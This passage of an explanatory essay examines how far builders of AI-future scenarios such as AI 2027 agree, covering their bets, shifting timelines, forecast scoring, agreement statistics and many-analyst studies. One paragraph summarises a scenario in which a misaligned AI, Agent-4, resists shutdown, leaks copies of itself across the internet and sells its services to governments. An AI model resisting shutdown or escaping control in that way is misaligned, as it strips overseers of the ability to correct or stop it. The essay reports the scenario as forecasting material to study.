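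Within a few weeks of publication, the *AI 2027* team had confirmed two bets. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that by April 2028 *AI 2027* would look less accurate than the 2021 essay. Kulveit pays $800 if he loses and receives $100 if he wins, so the terms favour Kokotajlo's side if the new scenario has better than a one-in-nine chance of matching the old one's accuracy. The bet exposed a disagreement inside the team, because the colleague who announced it thought the chance was lower than that and wrote that "we're basically giving money away to Jan".

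Most of the other offers depended mainly on whether AI would start rapidly improving itself in 2027 or 2028. The team asked instead for conditional bets on what would happen if it did. Those would test the rest of the scenario, which a bet on timing does not.

Lifland told AXRP that some people had submitted alternative scenarios for the prize but that "they weren't as exciting as we'd hoped". There seems to be no public list of winners.

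In an early alternative to *AI 2027*, a writer called Yitzi imagined a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest delaying the takeoff into the next decade. The *AI 2027* team replied that this could happen. Suppose each of these shocks has a 30% chance. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave out all three, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Yitzi and the team could therefore have agreed on every probability and still written different stories. Lifland has since said that *AI 2027* probably contained too few surprises.

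A later alternative is easier to compare with *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the original's dates but changes two main assumptions. Three American companies are nearly tied, where the original had one clear leader, and the misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists when its company moves to shut it down. In the original's hopeful ending, the shutdown works. In the new version, by November 2027 Agent-4 has leaked copies of itself across the internet and begun offering its services to dozens of governments. The two changes explain most of this difference, but not all of it, because the new scenario also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent. The *AI 2027* team helped shape the new scenario, so it is closer to a variation by the same builders than to a second opinion.

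### How the authors' own forecasts moved

*AI 2027* was written by people who disagreed about when AGI would arrive. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists each author's median, the date by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 years |
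| January 2024 (first draft begins) | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 years |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 4 years |

The gap shrank to three years by publication, partly because of evidence, such as AI systems scoring better on research tasks than Lifland had guessed. But he thinks he moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. Agreement reached this way is weak support for a forecast.

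The story shows little of this. By publication both medians were later than 2027, though 2027 was still the team's single most likely year. Lifland said that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group, co-wrote the supporting forecast of when AI would match the best programmers. It had expected that to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did, which someone who read only the story would not have known. If the differences between builders are informative, a single story conveys them poorly.

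The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

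The largest change came in November, after METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's own contribution had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

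Strong new evidence led the authors to agree on the year, though no one required them to. The same report influenced all of them more than anything else did, so their agreement was not independent. They also remained quite uncertain, putting the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at anywhere from 35% to 65%.

Readers of the AI Futures Project blog had argued in August about how to interpret the earlier differences. One wrote that if the authors could not convince each other, studying their work would not change his own view much. Another replied that forecasters reaching different speeds from similar information was "interesting in itself". The second reader has the better case when the forecasters explain where they disagree. Lifland had done so in January, explaining that he expected AGI a year and a half sooner than the team's model predicted because the model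 left out AI's effects on chip research and on the wider economy.

### Waiting for events to judge

Debate did not settle one dispute about *AI 2027*, but events over ten months largely settled it in the critic's favor. Soon after publication, the writer Max Harms objected that the scenario was too quick to assume a single leading American company. The *AI 2027* team replied that most industries have a technological leader, and the scenario put rivals three to nine months behind. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) acknowledged that the real lead looked more like zero to two months.

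Most scoring is messier, because someone has to choose which measure to use and when to judge. The same review found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure averages over categories of prediction; if every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%, largely because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. A critic writing in Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's effect on the speed of research, arguably the most important measure, had reached only 17% of its predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. In November the authors concluded that the speed-up in research was ahead of schedule, though a judge who had made a final assessment in February would have called the scenario far too fast.

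The authors can answer that they don't need a final verdict. They describe their method as writing a detailed path, waiting, checking how closely events have followed it, and adjusting the forecast. A scenario is still useful for that when events move at two-thirds of the speed it predicted.

This helps much less with catastrophe. In the race ending, humanity dies in 2030, and Lifland puts the point of no return around the end of 2027, so nobody can score the forecast's main claim in time to use the result. The authors can point to their record on earlier steps, but they say their forecasts up to 2026 are much better grounded than the later ones. Extending a trend in computing power takes different skills from judging whether an AI will hide its goals.

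Rival scenario builders may keep their views even if a scenario's early predictions score well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people can expect the same benchmark results and still disagree about when AGI will come, because some think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. It gives Lifland and the start-up Mechanize as an example.

The November forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, but the same update calls for an industry-wide pause. If that call succeeded, the forecasts could become impossible to score, as could also happen if Team A's advice succeeded.

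The success of the 2021 essay could be luck. Suppose 200 people write scenarios, of whom 20 are skilled and have a 20% chance of producing one that looks impressive five years later. The other 180 have a 2% chance each. On average, four skilled writers and 3.6 lucky ones will succeed, so a writer with one success has about a 53% chance of being skilled, which is well above the original 10% but still close to even. If the same writer succeeds again, the chance rises to about 92%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Kokotajlo's second scenario matters more than further praise for his first, and why Kulveit's bet was sensible.

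Longer records would help more. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This is enough to show that its forecasts are neither wild guesses nor reliably right, although the score also depends on how hard the predictions were. A team that writes one scenario every few years would need decades to build a comparable record.

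### What each defence concedes

People who treat scenarios as aids to thought require each one to be plausible and internally consistent. They accept that if one team includes a future that another calls impossible, one of them has made a mistake. At least in Convergence Analysis's version of this view, they also accept that choosing between strategies may require a judgement about likelihood. But they don't think two teams should have to produce the same futures before anyone has to choose a strategy.

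People who sign their forecasts concede more. They think builders who give different dates for the same event can't all be right. They expect forecasts to converge as evidence accumulates, and their own did in November 2026. They object only when builders agree sooner than the evidence justifies.

Neither group has much reason to want a government's policy to depend on which team it hired, so their disagreement with Lloyd and Schweizer is narrower than it first appears. They disagree about whether events and dates should match across teams, and about how much the advice changes when they do not. Neither defence is much help to a government that can pay for only one report and has to act on it in 2027, because it has one set of futures instead of ten and nobody can score that set yet.

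## How agreement between scenario builders can be measured

Agreement between two scenarios about 2032 can be measured by asking the same question about both and comparing the answers. The question might be which events happen, how likely each one is, how the story ends, or what the government should do. Until someone chooses the question, "agreement" has no clear meaning, and a single figure for overall similarity would mean very little. The four levels of agreement in the invented case also need different measures, because a list of events is a different kind of answer from a ranking or a yes-or-no judgement.

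### Events

For lists of events, the usual measure is the Jaccard index. It divides the number of items that appear on both lists by the number of distinct items on either:

J = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

An index of 0 means the lists have nothing in common, and 1 means they are identical. Suppose Team A's story contains ten main events, Team B's contains eight, and three appear in both. That makes 15 distinct events, so the index is 3/15 = 0.20.

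The index depends on which events a reader counts as the same, though, and with broad enough labels almost any two disaster stories would agree. In Team A's story, AI agents shut down power and water, while in Team B's, criminals attack banks and payment networks. A reader who labels both "attack on critical infrastructure" counts a fourth shared event, which raises the index to 4/14, or 0.29.

The index also doesn't correct for chance agreement. If two teams each pick ten events at random from a menu of 20, they will share about five on average, which gives an index of about a third. With a menu of 200, the average index would be below 0.03. The index also ignores the order of events, so two stories can score a perfect 1 even if an accident sets off an arms race in one and the arms race causes the accident in the other.

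Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used the index on data similar to event lists. They studied media reports of AI incidents and how organisations responded, such as by opening an investigation or denying responsibility. Two annotators separately labelled 300 records, choosing up to five of 32 labels for each. Across all records, they shared 931 of 1,417 labels, an index of 0.66, but they chose exactly the same set for only 27% of records.

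The annotators saw the label names without definitions, which probably lowered their agreement. But a language model had already reduced each article to a short list of actions. Two people reading a 50-page scenario would first have to decide what its main events were, so their agreement might well be below 0.66.

### Rankings and probabilities

If two teams rank the same dangers, a rank correlation shows how similar their orders are. Spearman's version is

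ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

Suppose Teams A and B rank five routes to catastrophe identically, except that their first and second places are swapped. Two routes each differ by one place between the rankings, so Σd² = 2 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Swapping the fourth and fifth routes instead would also give 0.9. A government that can prepare for only one route would care about the first swap but could ignore the second.

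A rank correlation also doesn't reflect how large the numbers are. If Team A gives three dangers probabilities of 1%, 2% and 4%, and Team B gives them 10%, 20% and 40%, the correlation is perfect even though Team B thinks each danger is ten times as likely. *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient* (Mondal, Cassese and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes consistency, which requires only the same rank order, from agreement, which requires the same values. The language models rated cybersecurity scenarios lower than human professionals did on every question, and their ratings were fairly consistent with the professionals' ratings but agreed with them less well.

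For probabilities, it is better to report the spread of the builders' estimates, for example as a range or standard deviation. Measuring the spread in percentage points can mislead when the risks are small, because a one-point increase doubles a risk of 1% but hardly changes a risk of 50%. Analysts can avoid this by using log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), on which the first increase is nearly 18 times as large as the second. These measures can't be used when builders decline to give probabilities.

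### Outcomes

Outcomes usually fall into categories, such as whether humans lose control of AI. The obvious measure is the share of scenarios that two readers classify in the same way, but they would match fairly often even if they answered at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at the level expected by chance, and negative when it is below that level.

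Suppose two readers sort 40 scenarios by whether humans lose control.

| | Reader 2: yes | Reader 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1: yes | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Reader 1: no | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The two readers agree on 28 of the 40 scenarios, so Pₒ = 0.70. Each reader says yes to 24 scenarios, or 60%. If they said yes that often without looking at the scenarios, both would say yes 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and both would say no 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so Pₑ = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.375, which means the readers achieved a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

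To compare builders, both readers need to classify both teams' scenarios. If one reader classified all of Team A's and the other all of Team B's, the government could easily mistake a difference between readers for a difference between teams.

A value of 0.375 counts as "fair" on a popular scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) points out that Landis and Koch themselves called the scale "clearly arbitrary". The methodologist Klaus Krippendorff is stricter about his own coefficient. He reports that researchers customarily require at least 0.8, and that 0.667 is the lowest acceptable value even for tentative conclusions.

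### Published figures for AI incidents

Reviewers of real AI incidents often fall short of that standard. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises small disagreements on an ordered scale less than large ones, was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for risk level under the European Union's AI Act.

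Ten incidents is a tiny sample, and MIT attributes some of the disagreement to incomplete reports. A scenario's author can state how many people die, so readers might find severity easier to judge in a scenario than in an incident report. They would get less help on questions the author didn't think to answer.

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), researchers classified 1,331 incidents involving children and checked their agreement on 150 of them. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was acceptable on the category of harm but only moderate on how the AI had failed. If the same pattern holds for people reading scenarios, they will agree more on how a scenario ends than on what caused the ending, but a government deciding what to prevent needs to know the cause.

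Rankings produced by different methods can differ much more than two readers do. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of security risks in language-model applications with a ranking derived from recorded incidents. Weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be no better than chance. The experts ranked prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) first and misinformation thirteenth, but these risks came twelfth and second in the incident data.

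The incident data don't prove the experts wrong. The data were so uncertain that prompt injection could have ranked anywhere from 4th to 18th, and they exclude unreported attacks.

### When a category is rare

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every case falls into one category, as might happen if readers were looking for the few scenarios that end in human extinction. Popchanovska and colleagues' annotators had this problem with the label "Conflict of Interest Protections". Both applied it to one record, only one of them applied it to nine others, and neither applied it to the remaining 290. They agreed on 97% of records, but kappa was only 0.17 because they used the label so rarely that they would have agreed on more than 96% by chance.

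Kappa is also unstable here. If the annotator who used the label less often had applied it to one more of the records that the other had flagged, a change of one judgement in 300, kappa would have risen from 0.17 to 0.32.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a different coefficient, AC1, when more than about 60% of cases fall into one category. AC1 corrects for much less chance agreement in such cases. It is high for this label, at about 0.97, mainly because the annotators agreed on the 290 records to which neither gave the label. The counts are more informative about the rare category. The annotators agreed on only one of the ten records that either of them flagged, which would be a poor result for extinction scenarios whatever the coefficient.

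### More readers, and more teams

Cohen's kappa compares two readers who have both classified everything. Krippendorff's alpha is the better choice when there are more than two, when some readers skip some scenarios, or when the answers are ordered or numerical. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* notes that it can handle missing ratings as long as at least two people have rated each item. Alpha is defined as

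α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings in the study were shuffled among the items. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two answers, so that "severe" and "catastrophic" can count as closer than "harmless" and "catastrophic".

In the example, the two readers disagreed on 30% of the 40 scenarios. They gave 48 yes ratings and 32 no ratings in total, so two ratings drawn at random from the 80 would differ 2 × 48 × 32/(80 × 79) = 48.6% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.30/0.486, or about 0.38, almost the same as kappa. If 12 readers each had time for only 15 scenarios, the government could still calculate alpha, but not Cohen's kappa.

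Recommendations are also categories, so agreement between them can be measured in the same way. Suppose the government gives its brief to ten teams. Six recommend inspectors inside AI companies, three recommend backup payment systems, and one recommends a state-funded AI developer. Of the 45 possible pairs of teams, 15 + 3 = 18 agree, or 40%. This percentage is a good description of how much the advice depends on the team.

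Alpha, however, is exactly zero. It would also be zero if nine teams had recommended inspectors and only one had disagreed. The formula compares disagreement among answers to the same brief with disagreement among all the answers in the study, and with a single brief those are the same answers. If all ten teams agreed, alpha would be 0/0, which is undefined.

### How much of the variation comes from the builders

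The same problem arises with numbers, and a simple model shows why. Suppose several teams each receive several briefs, and for each one they score the danger from 0 to 100. Mondal and colleagues set out the standard model for data of this kind:

score = mean + case + analyst + remainder

The mean is the average score over all teams and briefs. The case term is how much more or less dangerous a brief looks to teams in general. The analyst term is how far a team tends to score above or below the others. The remainder is everything else. If these terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores.

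Suppose the case variance is 50, the analyst variance is 30 and the remainder is 20. The share of variance due to the case is then

50 / (50 + 30 + 20) = 0.50

Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is also the expected correlation between the scores of two randomly chosen teams, because the case term is the only part their scores have in common. Here, half of the variation in danger scores comes from the brief, and the other half from who did the work and from chance. If the government needed only to rank the briefs, it could ignore the analyst variance, and the share would rise to 50/70, or 0.71.

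Averaging several teams' scores improves matters. The case term is the same for every team, so its variance stays at 50. The other terms differ from team to team and partly cancel out, so with *k* independent teams their combined variance falls from 50 to 50/*k*. The share due to the case becomes

50 / (50 + 50/*k*)

This is 0.67 for two teams, 0.83 for five and 0.90 for nine. A government that wanted scores to depend almost entirely on the brief would have to pay for about nine teams.

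The calculation assumes that the teams' errors are independent, so it tends to give too high a coefficient in fields where everyone consults the same people. If one adviser persuades all the teams to overrate biological weapons, they will all score the brief on biology too high. In the model, this shared mistake looks the same as a real difference between briefs, so it can raise the coefficient.

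### Why one brief is not enough

Now suppose the government sends out only one brief. The teams' scores will have a variance of about 30 + 20 = 50, or a standard deviation of about seven points. That spread is useful to know, but it can't be turned into a reliability coefficient, because estimating the case variance takes more than one brief. If the case variance across different briefs were 450, teams could easily tell the briefs apart and the ICC would be 0.90. If it were 5, the ICC would be 0.09, with the same spread between teams on the single brief.

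Bobak, Barr and O'Malley (2018), in *Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations*, show how much the intra-class correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure of agreement between raters, can depend on the cases rated. The same two raters used the same tool to score how far doctors and patients made decisions together in 311 recorded consultations from three studies. The ICC was 0.82 in one study, 0.30 in another and 0.64 in the third.

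Bobak and colleagues warn that pooling very different cases can inflate measured agreement. A scenario study could get a high coefficient by adding a brief about spam filters that every team scores as harmless. The briefs should vary about as much as the questions the government expects to ask.

One brief is enough to show an official that the advice depends on which team they hire. For example, ten teams might split six, three and one between three conclusions. It takes several briefs to find out whether the teams differ in general or only on that question.

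Even with several briefs, some of the variation remains unexplained. It combines a team's particular reaction to one brief with within-analyst variation, which is how much the team's answers would differ if it did the same brief again. Separating the two requires repeating the work, which is difficult with people, because they remember their first answer, but easy with AI models. In MIT's study, researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same rating 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. Someone comparing two single runs of Haiku could therefore mistake its inconsistency for disagreement between two analysts.

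### Whether an interpretation can be scored

Many qualitative researchers, who study texts and interviews more than numbers, think this kind of measurement is based on a misunderstanding of what a reader does. The best-known critics are the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed a form of thematic analysis, a method for finding patterns of meaning in texts. In their version, a researcher develops labels, or codes, while reading instead of applying a fixed list. They regard the researcher's own perspective as a resource. In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke call it "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless" to demand proof of coding reliability from such work.

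Suppose a former soldier and a labour economist read the notes from the same tabletop exercise. The soldier writes about a breakdown in the chain of command, and the economist writes about officials who never asked which workers would lose their jobs. In Braun and Clarke's view, neither has made a coding error the other could correct.

They also doubt that a high score means much. The University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis*, which sets out their approach, argues that agreement may only show that two researchers had the same training. It adds that fixed codebooks often lead to rather superficial labels, because several people have to be able to apply them the same way.

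*Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) argues that measuring agreement makes an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate. McDonald and colleagues think agreement statistics suit projects in which several people apply an existing codebook or want to report numbers, but can do harm when developing the labels is part of the analysis or when only the person who was in the room can make sense of the notes. In their sample of research on how people use computers, only about one in nine qualitative papers reported such a statistic.

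That distinction works well for AI exercises. Two people reading the same notes should arrive at about the same count of groups that asked for inspectors, such as 19 of 26, but they could reasonably disagree about whether the players ever really trusted one another.

But a government may act on either kind of finding, and it can want to know whether another reader would have told it something different without thinking that either reader is wrong. Braun and Clarke's view implies that readers will often differ. Comparing several analysts' readings, as Armstrong and colleagues did with a single transcript, is compatible with that view if nobody treats the differences as mistakes. The analyst term in the variance model can also reflect differences in outlook as well as error.

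Their warning about training is harder to answer. The two readers with a kappa of 0.375 disagreed on 12 scenarios. Suppose that eight of these, four in each direction, involve people voluntarily handing decisions over to AI. If a supervisor adds a rule that a voluntary handover counts as losing control, the readers now agree on 36 of the 40 scenarios, and kappa rises to 0.76. Their classifications have become more reliable, but the scenarios are the same, and the readers may still disagree about whether a society that gives up power on purpose has lost control. An official who saw only the new kappa would not know that they had disagreed.

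## How far analysts differ when they are given the same data

In a many-analyst study, organisers give several people or teams the same dataset and question, let each decide independently how to answer it, and compare the answers. Because the evidence is the same, any differences must come from the analysts and their choices. Readers of ordinary research seldom see these differences, since one team usually analyses a dataset and publishes one main result.

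Even with a complete dataset, an analyst has to decide which records to drop, how to turn an idea such as "support for social policy" into a number, which statistical model to use, and which covariates to include. A covariate is a factor the analyst holds constant to make a comparison fair, such as age in a study of heart disease.

Analysts can differ in their numerical estimates of an effect's size and in their verdicts, which are the conclusions they draw in words, such as that the evidence supports a claim. Two analysts can reach the same verdict from very different estimates, or opposite verdicts from nearly identical ones.

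### Referees and red cards

In the best-known study of this kind, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards, which send a player off, to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Their data covered 2,053 male players in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the referees they had met during their careers. Two raters who did not know the research question scored the players' skin tone from photographs.

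Twenty-nine teams with a total of 61 analysts completed the project. Each team first chose its own method, then received comments from about five other teams and could revise it. After seeing everyone's results, the analysts debated whether to adjust for a player's club and league, and ten teams reran their models without those adjustments. These exchanges should have brought the teams' final answers closer together.

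The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1 means that skin tone makes no difference, and 1.31 means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. Twenty teams found a statistically significant increase in the odds for players with darker skin, meaning one that would be unlikely to appear by chance if skin tone made no difference. The other nine found no significant effect in either direction.

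The analysts disagreed less than the range suggests. Of the 29 estimates, 22 lie between 1.10 and 1.48. The highest had a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so that team learned almost nothing about the size of the effect.

The verdicts are also misleading. One team estimated a ratio of only 1.03, but the result was significant because its interval ran from 1.01 to 1.05. Another team estimated 1.28, but the result was not significant because its interval ran from 0.77 to 2.13. Someone who heard only the verdicts would think the first team had found more bias.

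Some of the spread probably came from the question itself, which can be read in two ways. Taken literally, it calls for a plain comparison between players with dark and light skin. Testing whether referees are biased, however, requires comparing players in similar situations, because a defender may have more occasion to commit a serious foul than a winger. Two teams that understood the question differently could therefore both be right. Three teams adjusted only for the number of games, while 20 adjusted for a player's position, and the 29 teams used 21 different combinations of covariates.

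Only 38 of the 61 analysts held a doctorate, but Silberzahn and colleagues found that differences in expertise did not readily explain the spread in results. Neither did prior beliefs or the ratings that analysts gave one another's methods. With only 29 teams, though, they could have missed a weak or moderate relationship.

### Immigration and support for social policy

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tried to record every step that could explain why analysts given the same data reach different results. They asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams used yearly immigration figures and an international survey that covered 31 countries between 1985 and 2016. They submitted their plans before running their models, and everyone who finished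 became a co-author whatever they found, which removed the usual reward for a striking result.

The teams produced 1,253 usable estimates. About 58% showed no significant effect, 25% showed that immigration reduced support and 17% showed that it increased support. Some teams gave separate verdicts for the number of immigrants in a country and for the yearly change in that number, which made 89 verdicts in all. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 held that the data could not test it. (The paper gives the share in support as 28.5%, but 23 of 89 is 25.8%.)

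Breznau and colleagues identified 166 decisions behind these models and tried to explain the results using the 107 that at least three teams had made. The research design accounted for 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, and the researchers' characteristics for at most another 1.2%. About 95% remained unexplained. When the organisers simulated 2,304 models themselves, 23 decisions explained only 16% of the variance, which suggests that the results depend more on how choices combine than on any one of them.

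The verdicts were also hard to predict. The share of a team's results that statistically supported its verdict explained only about a third of the variation in verdicts. Each team decided for itself what counted as support, and teams evidently interpreted similar numbers differently.

In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. Two measures of immigration and six survey questions, on subjects from jobs to housing, give at least 12 versions of the hypothesis, and there is no reason to expect the same answer to each. Engzell also doubted that the data suited a causal question, and noted that much of the variation was between models from the same team.

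In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) put the share of variance between teams at 11.2%. The other 88.8% was within teams, so two models from one team typically differed by about 94% as much as two models from different teams (the square root of 0.888). Breznau and colleagues could not explain 82.4% of the variance between teams, but that is only about 9% of the total variance (82.4% of 11.2%). Most of the unexplained 95%, the "hidden universe" in their title, was therefore within teams.

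Breznau and Rinke replied that the differences between teams still led to opposing conclusions, and that the variation remained after they had accounted for the measures each team used. They accepted that more precise hypotheses might reduce it, but thought nobody yet had the evidence to say by how much. Engzell's argument is stronger on the estimates, but Breznau and Rinke's is stronger on the conclusions, because a team that runs 17 models, about the average here, still tends to give readers one conclusion.

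A second criticism was that the estimated effects were small. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, calculated that in 90% of the estimates, a one-unit rise in immigration went with a change in support of at most 0.037 standard deviations in either direction. The survey had tens of thousands of respondents, so even a tiny effect could be statistically significant. Mathur and colleagues narrowed the range to 0.014 either side of zero by removing statistical error. That correction may go too far, because teams that analyse the same survey share much of its sampling error.

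In *Reply to Mathur et al*, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) agreed that statistical significance can be a poor guide to evidence, but added that social scientists still rely on it. Many of the teams in their own study had declared the hypothesis supported despite the small effects. The teams therefore reported different conclusions even though nearly all of their estimates were close to zero.

### A clearer question, and other fields

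If analysts disagree because questions are vague, careful wording should reduce the disagreement. Kowall, Ahrenfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, asked 16 groups whether marital status "influences" the "incidence" of heart disease and stroke. They chose "influences" to signal a question about causes, and "incidence", which refers to new cases, to suggest following healthy people over time. They also told the groups to compare people who had never married with married people living with their partner.

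Six of the 16 groups nevertheless relied wholly or partly on a snapshot of who already had the disease. One group decided that the question was not about causes and did not adjust for any covariates. Eight gave no reason for their choice of covariates, and another chose them by gut feeling. The estimates ranged from 0.72 (a 28% lower risk for people who had never married) to 1.31 (a 31% higher risk).

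In this case the organisers could trace much of the disagreement. One team changed a single choice at a time. Switching from a snapshot to following people over time moved the relative risk from 0.76 to 1.10. Varying the definitions of marriage and disease moved it only between 1.10 and 1.23, and using each group's covariates in turn moved it only between 1.10 and 1.16. That first change had the largest effect, and it also changed what the groups were estimating, from the risk of having heart disease at a given moment to the risk of developing it.

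How much analysts disagree can also depend on the topic. Huntington-Klein and colleagues (2021) had seven researchers work on each of two questions in economics. According to Kowall and colleagues' summary, answers varied widely on compulsory schooling and teenage pregnancy but were much more consistent on health insurance and entrepreneurship, so either question alone would have given a misleading picture of how much economists differ.

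In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld and colleagues (2024) call this kind of spread a nonstandard error. It measures how much an estimate varies when different people analyse the same data, whereas a standard error measures how much it would vary across new samples. The researchers asked 164 teams to test the same hypotheses on the same financial market data, and found that the two kinds of error were about equally large. If the two errors are independent, the total uncertainty is about 1.4 (√2) times what a single team would report. In Huntington-Klein and colleagues' study, the spread between researchers was three to four times the typical standard error.

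These results are hard to combine. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (2024) reviewed the many-analyst studies in social science and found only three, covering five hypotheses, with estimates in comparable units. It left out the immigration study because each team had reported several results and it was unclear which one to count. Five hypotheses are too few to describe a field, especially if organisers tend to pick questions they expect analysts to disagree on.

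### A hundred published studies

Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) answered that criticism in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* by starting from a random sample. They drew 100 papers from those published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields from criminology to economics, and selected one claim from each. At least five analysts reanalysed the original data for each claim. In total, 457 analysts completed 504 reanalyses.

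Each analyst did two tasks. For the first, they ran any analyses they liked and gave a verdict on whether the results supported the original claim. For the second, they produced an estimate, a single statistic that the organisers could compare with one in the paper. The organisers sometimes specified which records or measures to use for the estimate.

To compare the estimates, Aczel and colleagues converted them, where they could, to Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If exam marks have a standard deviation of ten points, a teaching method that raises the average mark by four points has a *d* of 0.4. The researchers counted two results as the same if they were within 0.05 of each other, or half a point on that exam. They also tried a wider limit of 0.2, or two points.

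| Measure of agreement with the original paper | Individual reanalyses that agreed | Studies in which every reanalysis agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate within 0.05 of Cohen's *d* | 34% | 5% |
| Estimate within 0.20 of Cohen's *d* | 57% | 23% |
| Same verdict | 74% | 34% |

The figure of 34% refers to two separate results, the share of individual estimates that fell within the narrow band and the share of claims supported by every analyst who tested them.

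Only 2% of the 504 verdicts were that the effect ran in the opposite direction from the original finding, and another 24% were that the data showed no effect or were inconclusive. A press release from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, *Same Data, Different Results* (2026), described the analysts' conclusions as "completely different" from the original ones, which is wrong for about three in four of them.

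Disagreement was also concentrated in some of the claims, because some were easier to confirm than others. All five analysts confirmed the same 34% of claims. If each had independently had a 73.6% chance of confirming any claim, all five would have confirmed only about 22% (0.736⁵).

Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data, where researchers record what happens without intervening. The charts in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* show 44% of estimates from experiments within the narrow band, against 28% from observational studies. Aczel and colleagues suggest that experiments leave analysts less room to differ because experimenters control more of the circumstances and have fewer variables.

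The 100 papers were randomly sampled but are not typical of everything published. The organisers needed the original data, dropped papers whose results they had tried and failed to reproduce, and rejected claims too ambiguous to match with a single statistic. These requirements probably favoured sturdier claims, so analysts might agree less about the literature as a whole.

The analysts also saw the original paper, including its methods and its answer, so some may have stayed close to the published approach. Others may have looked for something new to say, as researchers have good reason to do. Nobody knows which was more common. Aczel and colleagues considered hiding the methods, but thought this might remove information that analysts needed to understand the claim.

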